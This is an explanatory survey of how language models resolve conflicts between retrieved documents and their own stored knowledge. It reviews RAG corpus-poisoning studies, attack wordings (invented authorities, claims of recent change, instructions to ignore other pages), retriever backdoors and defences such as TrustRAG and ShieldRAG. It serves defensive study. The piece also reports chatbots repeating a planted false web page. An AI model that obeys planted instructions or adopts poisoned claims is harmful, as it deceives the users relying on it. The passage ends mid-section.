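# Resolving conflicts between in-context evidence and a language model's own knowledge

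## What is a conflict between evidence and a model's own knowledge?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues, and it learns facts in the process. Given the words "The capital of Hungary is", a model will normally continue with "Budapest" without looking anything up, because the fact is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Weights are also called parameters, so Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge. Many writers call it the model's memory.

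Parametric knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes, because the model's weights stay fixed after training. Developers therefore also give the model text at the time of use. This text, called in-context evidence, may be a web page, the output of a tool such as a database, or something the user typed.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way to supply such evidence. In a RAG system, a retriever turns the question and every passage in a corpus of documents into vectors, then picks the few passages whose vectors best match the question's. The 2020 system chose five or ten out of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. The generator, which is the language model itself, then receives the question and those passages and writes the answer.

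Lewis and colleagues wanted to be able to replace a system's knowledge without retraining it. To test this, they listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the system who held each post, once with the older Wikipedia as its corpus and once with the newer. When the corpus and question were from the same year, it got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong year's corpus, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the corpus can therefore help keep a system current, but it also means that anyone who edits the corpus can change the system's answers.

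The model's weights still contribute to its answers when it is given retrieved passages. On one standard set of questions, the same system answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, presumably from memory with some help from clues in the text. An answer can therefore draw on both the weights and the passages, and a reader usually cannot tell which one a given sentence came from.

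### Three kinds of conflict, and a museum

In-context evidence and a model's own knowledge can contradict each other, and each can contradict itself. Xu and colleagues based the now standard classification on these contradictions in a 2024 survey, and recent papers such as *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) still use it.

A *context-memory conflict* is a contradiction between in-context evidence and a model's parametric knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended while Argentina were football world champions, and whose prompt contains the news that Spain beat them in the 2026 final.

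An *inter-context conflict* is a contradiction among the pieces of in-context evidence. Two web pages may disagree, or a web page and a tool. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the category to software agents, whose saved notes about a user may contradict their written procedures for a task. (Developers call those notes "memory" as well, but they are text that the model reads and have nothing to do with its weights.)

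An *intra-memory conflict* is a conflict within the model's weights. The model answers the same question differently when it is reworded, typically because its training data contained conflicting information. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of it. Intra-memory conflict matters for the other two kinds mainly because it means that what the model "knows" may not be consistent. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, count a model as knowing something only if it gives the same answer under every rewording they try and also rejects the alternative.

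Suppose a model has learned that a museum is open on Mondays and has free entry. A user asks about a trip there next Monday, and the retriever returns four pages. Three match what the model learned, but the fourth lists the museum as closed on Mondays and charging for entry.

The fourth page conflicts with both the model's memory and the other three pages, so this is a context-memory conflict and an inter-context conflict at once. The model's memory and the three pages may amount to only one source, because the pages may all copy one old listing that the model also learned from during training. And if the museum had changed its policy last month, we would expect to find a single new page among many old ones.

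Somebody who wanted to keep visitors away would produce the same pattern with a lie. The wording of the page doesn't help much either, because a forger can also type the recent date and museum name that would reassure most readers. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing attack that adds institutional endorsements and fresh timestamps to a false document. Telling whether the fourth page is a true update or a planted lie requires information from outside its text, such as who controls the web address. The page could also be right about Mondays and wrong about the fee, or the reverse.

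### Why sources disagree

Sources usually disagree for reasons other than misinformation. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators read Google results for 458 questions and classify any conflict between them. The annotators found no conflict for 161 questions. For 115, the pages gave different but compatible answers, for another 115 they offered rival opinions or research findings, and for 62 some pages were out of date. The annotators found misinformation in the results for the remaining five.

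These are not natural rates, because Cattan and colleagues chose questions from collections that tend to produce disagreement. Augenstein reports that outright conflicts are rare in ordinary retrieved text, and rarer than artificial test sets suggest. The figure of five needs even more care. It describes the everyday web, where search engines push down the worst pages, and there is no sign that anyone was trying to manipulate the answers to those questions. It is therefore no guide to questions where someone stands to gain from a false answer.

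The category "misinformation" can also include honest mistakes. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, one page gives May 30 as the start date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. This looks like a mistake, because the season began on April 4, 2017, and ended on May 30. Whether a false page is a mistake or a lie hardly matters for the question at hand, since the right answer ignores it either way, but it does affect how much to trust other pages from the same source. A careless editor's other pages may be reliable, whereas a liar's deserve no trust, no matter how many there are.

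Splitting misinformation in two, and adding errors in the model's own memory, gives six causes:

| Cause | How it would look at the museum | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The facts changed | The museum began charging and closing on Mondays last month | Follow the newer page, perhaps mentioning the change |
| Memory was wrong all along | The model learned the hours from a faulty guidebook | Follow the pages against memory |
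| Honest mistake | The fourth page's writer mixed up two museums | Ignore the page on this point |
| Ambiguity | The fourth page gives winter hours, the others summer hours | Give both answers, each with its condition |
| Differing opinions | None about opening hours, but plenty about whether the museum is worth a visit | Report the views neutrally |
| Deliberate planting | A competitor wrote the fourth page | Ignore the page and distrust its author elsewhere |

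Ambiguity is an easily underrated cause of apparent conflict. Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came" and got 1933, 1937 and 1955 among the answers. The full articles described different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a first car, so the dates did not conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a medical example, in which one source names a broad syndrome, another names the specific pathogen behind it, and both diagnoses are correct. A system that accepts one answer and rejects the others in such a case makes an error that evidence about reliability would not have prevented.

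The first and last rows of the table are difficult because they call for opposite answers, yet the model may see identical text in both. The kind of fact narrows down the explanations a little. Augenstein distinguishes static facts, temporal facts that change over time, and disputable facts that depend on one's viewpoint. The year of a battle is static, so if a page contradicts the model's memory of it, the conflict must come from a mistake on one side or a lie. Opening hours are temporal, so in the museum example the fact may also have changed.

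When the cause of a conflict is unknown, a system can abstain, either by declining to answer or by reporting the conflict without choosing a side. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, train models to refuse when the documents cannot support an answer, but they object to refusing whenever sources disagree, arguing that a careful answer is often still possible. That seems right for the museum. Rather than refuse, the system would do better to tell the visitor that most pages list free entry on Mondays, that one does not, and that a phone call would settle it.

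### Faithful to the text, or true?

The table is based on the assumption that the aim is a true answer, but often the aim is something else. A lot of confusion in the research comes from not stating the aim.

An answer is *faithful* if the supplied text supports its claims, and *true* if those claims match the world. Yang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the share of a response's individual claims that the evidence supports, and they point out that a correct response scores badly if its claims came from outside that evidence. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) likewise warns that its context-use score reflects the input, not "real-world truth".

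Some tasks require a model to be faithful to the text it is given, even when that text is false. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave models small database records and asked them to restate the contents in sentences. Some of the records were deliberately false. When one dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. The model still failed the task, because it was asked to restate the record. Someone checking a database for errors, or translating a novel, needs the value on the page. Such corrections were unusual, and across nine models, false records lowered the average faithfulness score by only about 0.05 on a five-point scale. In the museum example, the matching task would be to translate the fourth page into Czech. The translation should say that the museum is closed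 on Mondays, regardless of who wrote the page or why.

The visitor who wants to know whether to come on Monday needs the truth. Here, faithfulness to the text is at best a way to get it, and it doesn't determine an answer because some of the four pages support "open" and others support "closed".

Sun and colleagues made the difference measurable by putting the same contradiction into several tasks. The model must answer from the supplied passage alone in the first task, answer from memory and ignore the passage in the second, and present both views in the third. Prompts that pushed models towards the passage helped with the first task but hurt performance on the second, so no single level of trust in context suits every use. The second task does not test truth, however, because it counts the model's stored answer as correct even when that answer is wrong.

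How to interpret an experiment depends on the aim. Suppose an attacker wrote the fourth page to deceive the model, and the model repeats it. The model does well on a test of faithfulness to the context but fails a security test. Similarly, a finding that models "over-rely on memory" may describe a defect or a defence, depending on whether they should have believed the text they resisted.

### The attacker

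Planted documents also appear outside the laboratory. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for a personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that does not exist. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026), both ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the ranking to users. Futurism adds that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, and that some chatbots noted the page might be a joke until Germain added "this is not satire".

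That case probably involved no conflict. Presumably no one else had ranked journalists by hot dogs, so neither the models' own knowledge nor other pages contradicted the claim. Rules for resolving contradictions cannot help when a planted page is the only source on a subject.

Where there is other evidence, most research on RAG security assumes roughly the same attacker, someone who can write to part of the corpus and nothing else. *DenialRAG* (2026) explains that this is plausible because the operator of a RAG system controls the retriever, the model and its standing instructions, but the documents may come from outside editors, indexed websites or internal contributors. Wei and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the system works and can inject documents, but cannot change the user's question, the retriever or the generator. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) also lets the attacker alter existing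 documents.

The attacker, who can use only text, must therefore write a document that resembles the question closely enough for the retriever to select it and that then leads the model to accept its claim. Researchers usually report the outcome as the attack success rate, which Wei and colleagues define as the share of targeted questions on which the response supports the attacker's chosen answer and does not support the correct one. This definition counts a refusal as a failed attack. A system that refused every question would therefore score zero, the best possible result, so the rate is of little use without the system's accuracy.

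The attacker can also plant only a limited number of documents, and that limit matters relative to how many documents the model reads. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) gives one to five planted documents as typical when the system retrieves ten, and Wei and colleagues plant up to five per question when the system retrieves five. Five documents are a tiny share of a corpus of millions of passages, but they can be half or all of the evidence the model reads. A rule that trusts the majority works in the museum case only as long as the attacker has written just one of the four pages.

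A planted document can contain a *planted false claim*, which is a false statement about the world, such as "The museum is closed on Mondays", or a *planted instruction*, which is a command to the model, such as an order to disregard the other pages and send the visitor to a particular ticket shop. Security researchers call planting false claims corpus poisoning and planting instructions indirect prompt injection, and they mostly study the two separately. The terms are used loosely, though, and Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, write about false information in prompt injections.

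Commands and false claims in retrieved text need different defences. A system loses little by ignoring every command in retrieved text, because web pages are not a legitimate source of instructions. But if it rejected every claim as well, there would be no point in retrieving text, so it has to weigh each claim against other evidence. The museum case is hard because it involves false claims.

Some sentences fall between commands and ordinary factual claims. "This is not satire" gives no instruction, but it is a claim about how much to trust the page it appears on. "Older guides still list free entry on Mondays; this is out of date" is a similar claim about the other three pages. Both the museum and someone lying about its prices would have good reason to include that sentence.

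## Which side do language models take when the two disagree?

Early experiments on this question gave very different results. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla et al., 2021) replaced the answer in each passage with a different name, date or number and measured how often models still gave the original answer. They did so about 47% of the time across seven models, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2023) instead gave models fluent passages that argued for a different answer throughout. The models dropped their own answer about 96% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata's summary.

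Differences in the passages' coherence probably explain much of the gap. Suppose an experimenter replaces "Paris" with "Oslo" in a passage about where to find the Louvre. The rest of the passage still mentions the Seine and the French kings, so it supports the old answer. A passage written about Oslo from the start has no such details. Jeripity Venkata proposes this explanation without testing it, but Fouilhé and colleagues tested something close to it on 31 models. They replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) that elaborated the same false claim. The false answer became more probable in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. The models also changed between 2021 and 2023, so coherence may not explain the whole gap.

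The amount of text also affects which side a model takes. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, trained question-answering systems to read many passages at once. When these systems gave either the original or the substitute answer, they gave the original less than 3.6% of the time on one set of questions and less than 8.5% on another. They relied more on memory when the retrieved passages were less likely to contain an answer.

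### Corrections and errors

If a test contains only false passages, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring everything it reads. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore included both correct and false passages in *ClashEval*. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and paired each with a real excerpt containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the excerpts, with errors ranging from slight to absurd.

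This let them separate two kinds of failure. *Prior bias*, the rate at which a model keeps its own wrong answer when the passage is right, was between 4% and 7% in all six models. *Context bias*, the rate at which a model adopts the passage's wrong answer when its own was right, was far higher, ranging from 31% for Claude Opus to 63% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, had a rate of 61%. (The text of the paper gives Claude Opus half these rates, apparently because it averages over both groups of questions.) All six models therefore accepted corrections readily, but most of them also adopted errors.

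The models did reject some errors, mainly extreme ones. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, then changed its answer to the correct 30 mg when shown the page from the reference work. When the figure on the page was changed to 45 mg, it answered 45, but when the figure was changed to 300 mg, it went back to 20. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that when they replaced a number with a piece of text that made no sense as an answer, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. This protects users from nonsense, but not from someone who deliberately supplies a plausible wrong figure such as 45 mg.

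Wu and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to adopt the passage's answer when it had assigned a low probability to its own answer. Adding four more related documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the false value but lowered their overall accuracy, because they more often gave an answer from neither the altered passage nor their memory.

### What happens when the model has already answered

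Jeripity Venkata ran a similar comparison on five newer models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. The study used 450 questions from PopQA, a collection of simple factual questions, split into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The "document" was one confident false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis).

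In the simplest condition, the model was given the false sentence followed by the question. In another, the user introduced the false sentence and repeated the question after the model had already answered it in the same conversation. In a smaller experiment on 100 of the questions, the model was instructed to answer from its own knowledge, with the false sentence still in the context. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

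| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, all facts | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, famous facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
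| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the conversation contained no earlier answer, four of the five models repeated the falsehood almost every time, even about famous subjects. Claude and GPT-5.5 repeated it less often when they had already answered, mostly because they did better on famous facts. Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time.

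Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model having committed to its earlier answer, but the wording of the prompt could also explain it. In the condition with the earlier answer, the user's message also began with "New source disagrees", which alerts the model to the conflict. Another condition told the model in a single message what it had said before, without that announcement, and Claude followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. Since the two conditions differ in both the conversation structure and the announcement, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

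The effect of fame also needs careful interpretation. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so their original answer was often wrong, presumably most often for obscure films and authors. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. In the single-message condition, Llama switched to the false answer in 57% of the cases where it had been right and 83% of those where it had been wrong. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two cases.

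The wording of the task had the largest effect in the study. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly ignored the sentence, while Llama and DeepSeek were much worse at following the instruction. That second prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, so the prompts differed in more than which source they named. Jeripity Venkata suggests that a standing instruction of this kind might partly protect a system against planted text, but notes that nobody has tested it against an attacker. Such an instruction would also make a model ignore correct updates. If the museum from the previous section really did start closing on Mondays last month, the model would still tell the visitor it was open.

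The study has other limits. The most important is that a single sentence with no argument or evidence is a poor stand-in for a web page. Most of the questions concern films, books and music. A program scored the answers by looking for matching strings of at least six characters, which can miss a short surname. Some of the false answers were absurd because the program drew them at random from answers to similar questions. In one sentence, the father of the American senator Rand Paul was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE.

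### Tasks that call for memory

Sun and colleagues used full passages and got a much less comforting result when they told models to rely on memory. They sorted contradictions by plausibility. If a model had learned that flying boulders carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction might say that the pull of Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one that an alien dance party did.

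In a task that required ignoring the passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave its stored answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Sun and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed the overall scores but not the pattern.

These results differ from those for GPT-5.5, which ignored the false sentence about 94% of the time. The models and prompts also differ, but the passages seem the most likely reason. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from collections of real disagreements, where each side has a text that supports it. A planted document will usually look more like one of those texts than like an isolated sentence about a film director, so the instruction to "use your own knowledge" probably protects less in practice than the 94%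 suggests.

GPT-5.2 also erred in the other direction, drawing on its stored answers when the task was to answer only from the passage. On that task, it scored about 31 points lower when passages were implausible than when they matched its memory.

A model's own knowledge also affects experiments in which it grades another model. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether 50 answers matched a reference answer, and it agreed with human annotators less than they agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer being graded also said yes, but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was only to judge whether the answer matched the reference.

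### Facts that change

A sensible reader would give up a remembered fact more easily if it were the kind that changes, but it is unsettled whether language models do the same. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) re-examines two earlier datasets, DynamicQA and MuLan, which had led to opposite conclusions about whether changeable facts are easier to override.

Jeripity Venkata studied the question by counting how often people had edited each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The number of edits did not predict whether a model followed the false sentence, but the subject's fame did. This is weak evidence about changeability, because the count covered edits to the whole entry, and an entry can be edited often even if the fact in question, such as who directed a film, never changes. For now, a developer cannot assume that a model will be more doubtful about facts that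 may have changed, such as a shop's opening hours, than about fixed ones, such as the date of a battle.

### Named sources and repeated claims

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how much a source's name matters when two pieces of in-context evidence disagree. They invented the people, buildings and events so that the models had no memory of the facts, and invented the sources so that no real reputation could interfere. Each of 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) saw two small tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between the two values. They compared the probability of each answer with and without source names, and reversed the order of the tables to cancel out any effect of position.

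Every model favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Larger circulation or more followers also helped a source, while a person's age, gender or academic title made only a small difference.

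In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly favoured one kind of source when resolving conflicts but rated the opposite kind as more credible when asked directly. Most models also rarely chose the option to say that the question had no answer, although the tables alone gave them no way to decide.

The prompt identified each source only by name, which a forger could also type, so ranking the civil registry above an anonymous account is less reasonable than it sounds. The ranking was also easy to overturn. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to favouring it over the government's.

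Schuster and colleagues then checked whether the models were counting witnesses or just copies:

- Two identical tables from two different users shifted the probabilities by 34 points on average.
- Two identical tables from the same user shifted them by 30 points.
- One table that named both users as its sources shifted them by only 6 points.

Nearly all of the effect came from repeating the text, and a second independent source added very little. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, since a second copy from the same person is not new evidence.

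Sun and colleagues saw a related effect with ordinary passages. They gave models one passage that matched their memory and one that contradicted it, and asked for both views. In 23% of their mistakes, the models gave only the contradicting answer. This share rose to 48% when the contradicting passage appeared several times, but stayed at 23% when the researchers added an explanation of why the stored answer was wrong. In this task, repeating the passage had more effect than arguing for it.

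Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only somewhat, and training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Google's Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, to give the same probabilities whether a table appeared once or twice, and combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. The effect of repetition in conflicts between government and social media sources fell from 33 points to 7. The training examples had involved only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to new kinds of source. It is unclear whether it would also extend from exact copies of tidy tables to paraphrased web pages, which matters because an attacker would presumably paraphrase.

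### The user as a third source

In a conversation, the user may also make claims. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested all three sources together in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge and school mathematics, preceded by statements from a user, a document, both or neither. Each statement was either right or wrong. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each source changes the odds of a correct answer.

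In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, the document influenced the model more than the user did. On average, the user's influence was about 90% of the document's. The gap grew with post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and converse. Meta's Llama models were influenced more by the user before that stage and more by the document after it. When the statements included detail specific to the question, labelling them as coming from the user or from a document made almost no difference.

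Li, Chu and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the corrections it receives but keeps fewer than half of its right answers when a source contradicts them. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the question set and the source. On the everyday questions, a wrong statement cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 7.3 bits, a factor of about 160. When the user was wrong and the document was right, or the reverse, the effects of their statements largely cancelled out.

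GPT-4o was among the models that relied most on their own knowledge here, which seems to conflict with its 61% context bias in ClashEval. But the two tests differ in how much reason they give a model to change its answer. An excerpt from a drug reference is a good reason to revise a dose the model barely remembers, while a bare assertion about common sense is little reason to revise anything.

Training on examples with right, wrong and conflicting statements made models harder to mislead. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy when given wrong statements rose from 11% to 52%. But when its own answer was wrong, the model accepted a correction 65% of the time, down from 92%. Part of the gain therefore came from following statements less often, whether right or wrong, and only part from better distinguishing between them.

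### Inside the network

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each containing attention heads that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model produces the next one. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found heads with opposite effects in the later layers. "Memory heads" made the stored answer more probable, while "context heads" made the answer in the text more probable. If each head had a fixed role, an engineer could adjust a model's reliance on documents by switching off either group.

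In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that the roles of attention heads are not fixed. They switched off one head at a time, mainly in a small Gemma model answering questions about capital cities, and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. They began with one-sentence contradictions and identified the four strongest memory heads. Switching off any one of these raised the probability of the false answer in the text by 11 to 18 percentage points.

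They then replaced the single sentence with a coherent false paragraph. Two of the four heads, which had supported the model's memory over the text, now did the opposite. Switching them off made the false answer less probable, by 13 and 17 points. A head's role can change with the input because the head operates on the output of earlier layers.

Switching off too many heads together weakened the benefit. Given a coherent false paragraph, the model assigned the true answer a probability of only 0.03. Switching off the single most helpful head to switch off raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the best ten lowered it to 0.14, because changes in earlier layers altered what the later heads received.

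Li, Chen and Tong's own method tries to avoid both problems. It selects only attention heads whose effect points the same way in every type of conflict. It then runs the model twice, saving those heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. This steered six small open models towards memory or towards the text, as required, more reliably than earlier techniques did. The operator still has to decide whether to favour memory or the text.

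### Which factors predict the outcome?

Which side a model takes depends partly on the model and the fact in question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tended to stick with memorised answers more often, although the strength of the tendency varied between model families. Part of the reason is that small models have memorised fewer facts. The smallest could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorised answer to stick with. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers prevailed more often when the fact was more famous, but fame made no difference in the two largest Qwen3 models. Those two may have been trained on so much text that they store even obscure facts firmly, or the word counts that Fouilhé and colleagues used to estimate fame may not match the models' training data.

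The developer controls other factors, and their effects are hard to predict. Post-training lowered the rate of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 in one version of Mistral's Ministral 3. The phrasing of the question had an even larger effect. In one Qwen3 model, switching between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate by 95 points, though the fact and the contradiction were the same. A rate measured with a single prompt therefore reflects that prompt at least as much as the model.

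Whoever writes a document controls the other factors: how coherent it is, how plausible its claim sounds, what source it names and how often it repeats itself. Coherence is the most dependable, since it favoured the text in all 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested.

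## How well do models and simple defences withstand planted documents?

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues picked a wrong answer for each target question and planted five short texts supporting it for a RAG system to retrieve. In most of their tests, the system gave that wrong answer more than 90% of the time.

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried several simple defences in *TriShieldRAG*, but these did little. Rewording the question before the search left attack success at 79% to 93%. Deleting duplicate texts changed nothing, because a language model had written each planted text separately. A filter for unnatural-sounding text did worse than chance, since the planted texts read fluently. When the system read 50 passages, the attack still worked 41% of the time.

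The headline figure comes from a setting that favours the attacker. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that the system read five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so the planted texts could be everything it read. When all the passages agree, the model has no conflicting evidence to weigh, so repeating their claim does not show that it weighs such evidence badly. A single planted text among genuine ones is a better test and probably more common.

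### One planted text among honest ones

*DenialRAG* tests eight models by putting one planted text of at most 100 words among the five passages a model reads. It uses 100 questions from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The system had answered them all correctly before the attack. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three collections. The cheaper models are Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini.

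| What the planted text does | Four cheaper models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer plainly | 55% | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| Cites invented authorities | 74% | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
| Asserts it in the style of an instruction | 78% | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |
| Presents it as a recent change | 77% | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |
| Names the right answer and denies it | 84% | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |

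Stronger models resist better on average, but newer models are not always safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all five types of text. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 by 13 to 39 points against four of them, but by only about five points against claims of a recent change.

Model size alone seems to matter little. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one PoisonedRAG text per question and found the false answer in 60 of 100 responses from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and in 57 of 100 from one with 70 billion. With five texts per question, the counts rose to 96 and 95. In all of those cases, at least one of the five texts would have been enough by itself to produce the false answer.

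Increasing the number of honest passages from four to 19 did not help either. *DenialRAG*'s own attack still succeeded 93% of the time on Mistral and 83% on Llama.

These figures count any response that contains the false answer, even one that mentions it in order to reject it. This may inflate them only slightly for a system without defences. Korn tested the claim of a recent change on GPT-5 mini with 921 questions from Natural Questions and had a language model judge whether each response adopted the false answer. The rate was 83%, the same as *DenialRAG* reports for that model, attack and collection, although Korn's system read ten passages instead of five.

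The tests also leave out some kinds of attack. In their survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe backdoors, planted texts that the retriever picks only when a question contains a particular trigger, so ordinary test questions would never reveal them.

### The same model in four systems

Korn also compared four different systems built on the same model, GPT-5 mini. For every question, the ten best-matching passages included at least one with the right answer.

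- The plain system gives the model ten passages and asks for an answer.
- The agent decides for itself what to search for and when to stop.
- The debate system assigns each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue for several rounds, and another copy writes the answer.
- The recursive system lets the model write small programs to search and compare about 2,600 passages on the topic.

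The table shows attack success only for questions that the system answered correctly without the planted text, and only when that text reached the model.

| System | Correct with no planted text | Attack success, ordinary false passage | Attack success, claim of a recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
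| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Searching again protects well against a stray error, but much less well against a text that argues the other sources are out of date. When such a text fooled the agent, 63% of its wrong answers repeated at least one of the attacker's stock phrases, compared with 34% for the plain system. More searching apparently did not make the model more suspicious of the argument.

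The recursive system did best, but Korn cannot tell why. The system may compare sources better, or the planted text may get lost among 2,600 passages. The *DenialRAG* result with 20 passages is a slight reason to doubt that dilution explains everything, though 20 is far fewer than 2,600. The recursive system is also slow, with a median answer time of 79.5 seconds, against 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for the plain system.

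The debate figures are weak evidence about debate in general, because Korn's version differed from the original design in several ways and gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without planted documents.

Models rarely point out the conflict. Under the stronger attack, the automatic judge counted 7.5% of the plain system's responses as both giving the right answer and flagging the contradiction. Human checks showed that the judge counts about twice as many such responses as it should, so the true figure is probably nearer 4%.

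### Checking documents against memory

An obvious precaution against planted documents is to compare documents with what the model already knows. Astute RAG (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) and TrustRAG (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) are two well-known defences that do this. Wei and colleagues outline both.

Astute RAG treats the model's memory as one more passage. In the museum example, where three pages list free entry on Mondays and a fourth disagrees, it would work like this:

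1. The model writes down what it knows: the museum opens on Mondays and entry is free.
2. The system adds this text to the four retrieved pages, with a label marking it as the model's own.
3. The model groups the texts that agree, notes where the groups conflict and drops anything irrelevant. It can repeat this step.
4. The model judges which information is most reliable and answers from that.

Memory would join the three matching pages, making it four texts against one, even if all four go back to the same old listing.

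TrustRAG filters the documents before it draws on the model's own knowledge. It converts each document into a vector and groups the vectors into clusters. Texts that an attacker wrote for the same question tend to be similar, so TrustRAG removes very tight clusters. It also measures how much wording the documents in a cluster share, to avoid removing a legitimate page that was grouped with planted ones. The model then writes out its own knowledge, compares it with the remaining documents and resolves any conflicts that are left.

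In the museum example, the clustering step could easily backfire, because a single planted page forms no cluster, while three honest pages copied from one listing look much like a coordinated attack. Something similar may have happened in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), where a version of this step, run on financial documents, removed 99% of the planted passages but also 66% of the honest ones.

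Wei and colleagues compared both defences with their own, ShieldRAG. It first discards passages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question. The model then answers from each remaining passage separately. For each candidate answer, ShieldRAG rewrites the question and searches again, leaving out passages it has already used. Finally, the model strips unsupported claims from the new passages, writes down what it knows and answers from both. ShieldRAG makes about nine model calls per question, compared with two for Astute RAG and three for TrustRAG, and takes nearly five times as long as plain RAG.

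The hardest test used Llama 3.1 8B, with five planted texts per question drawn from a mixture of three attacks. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success. The last row shows the same model's results with no documents.

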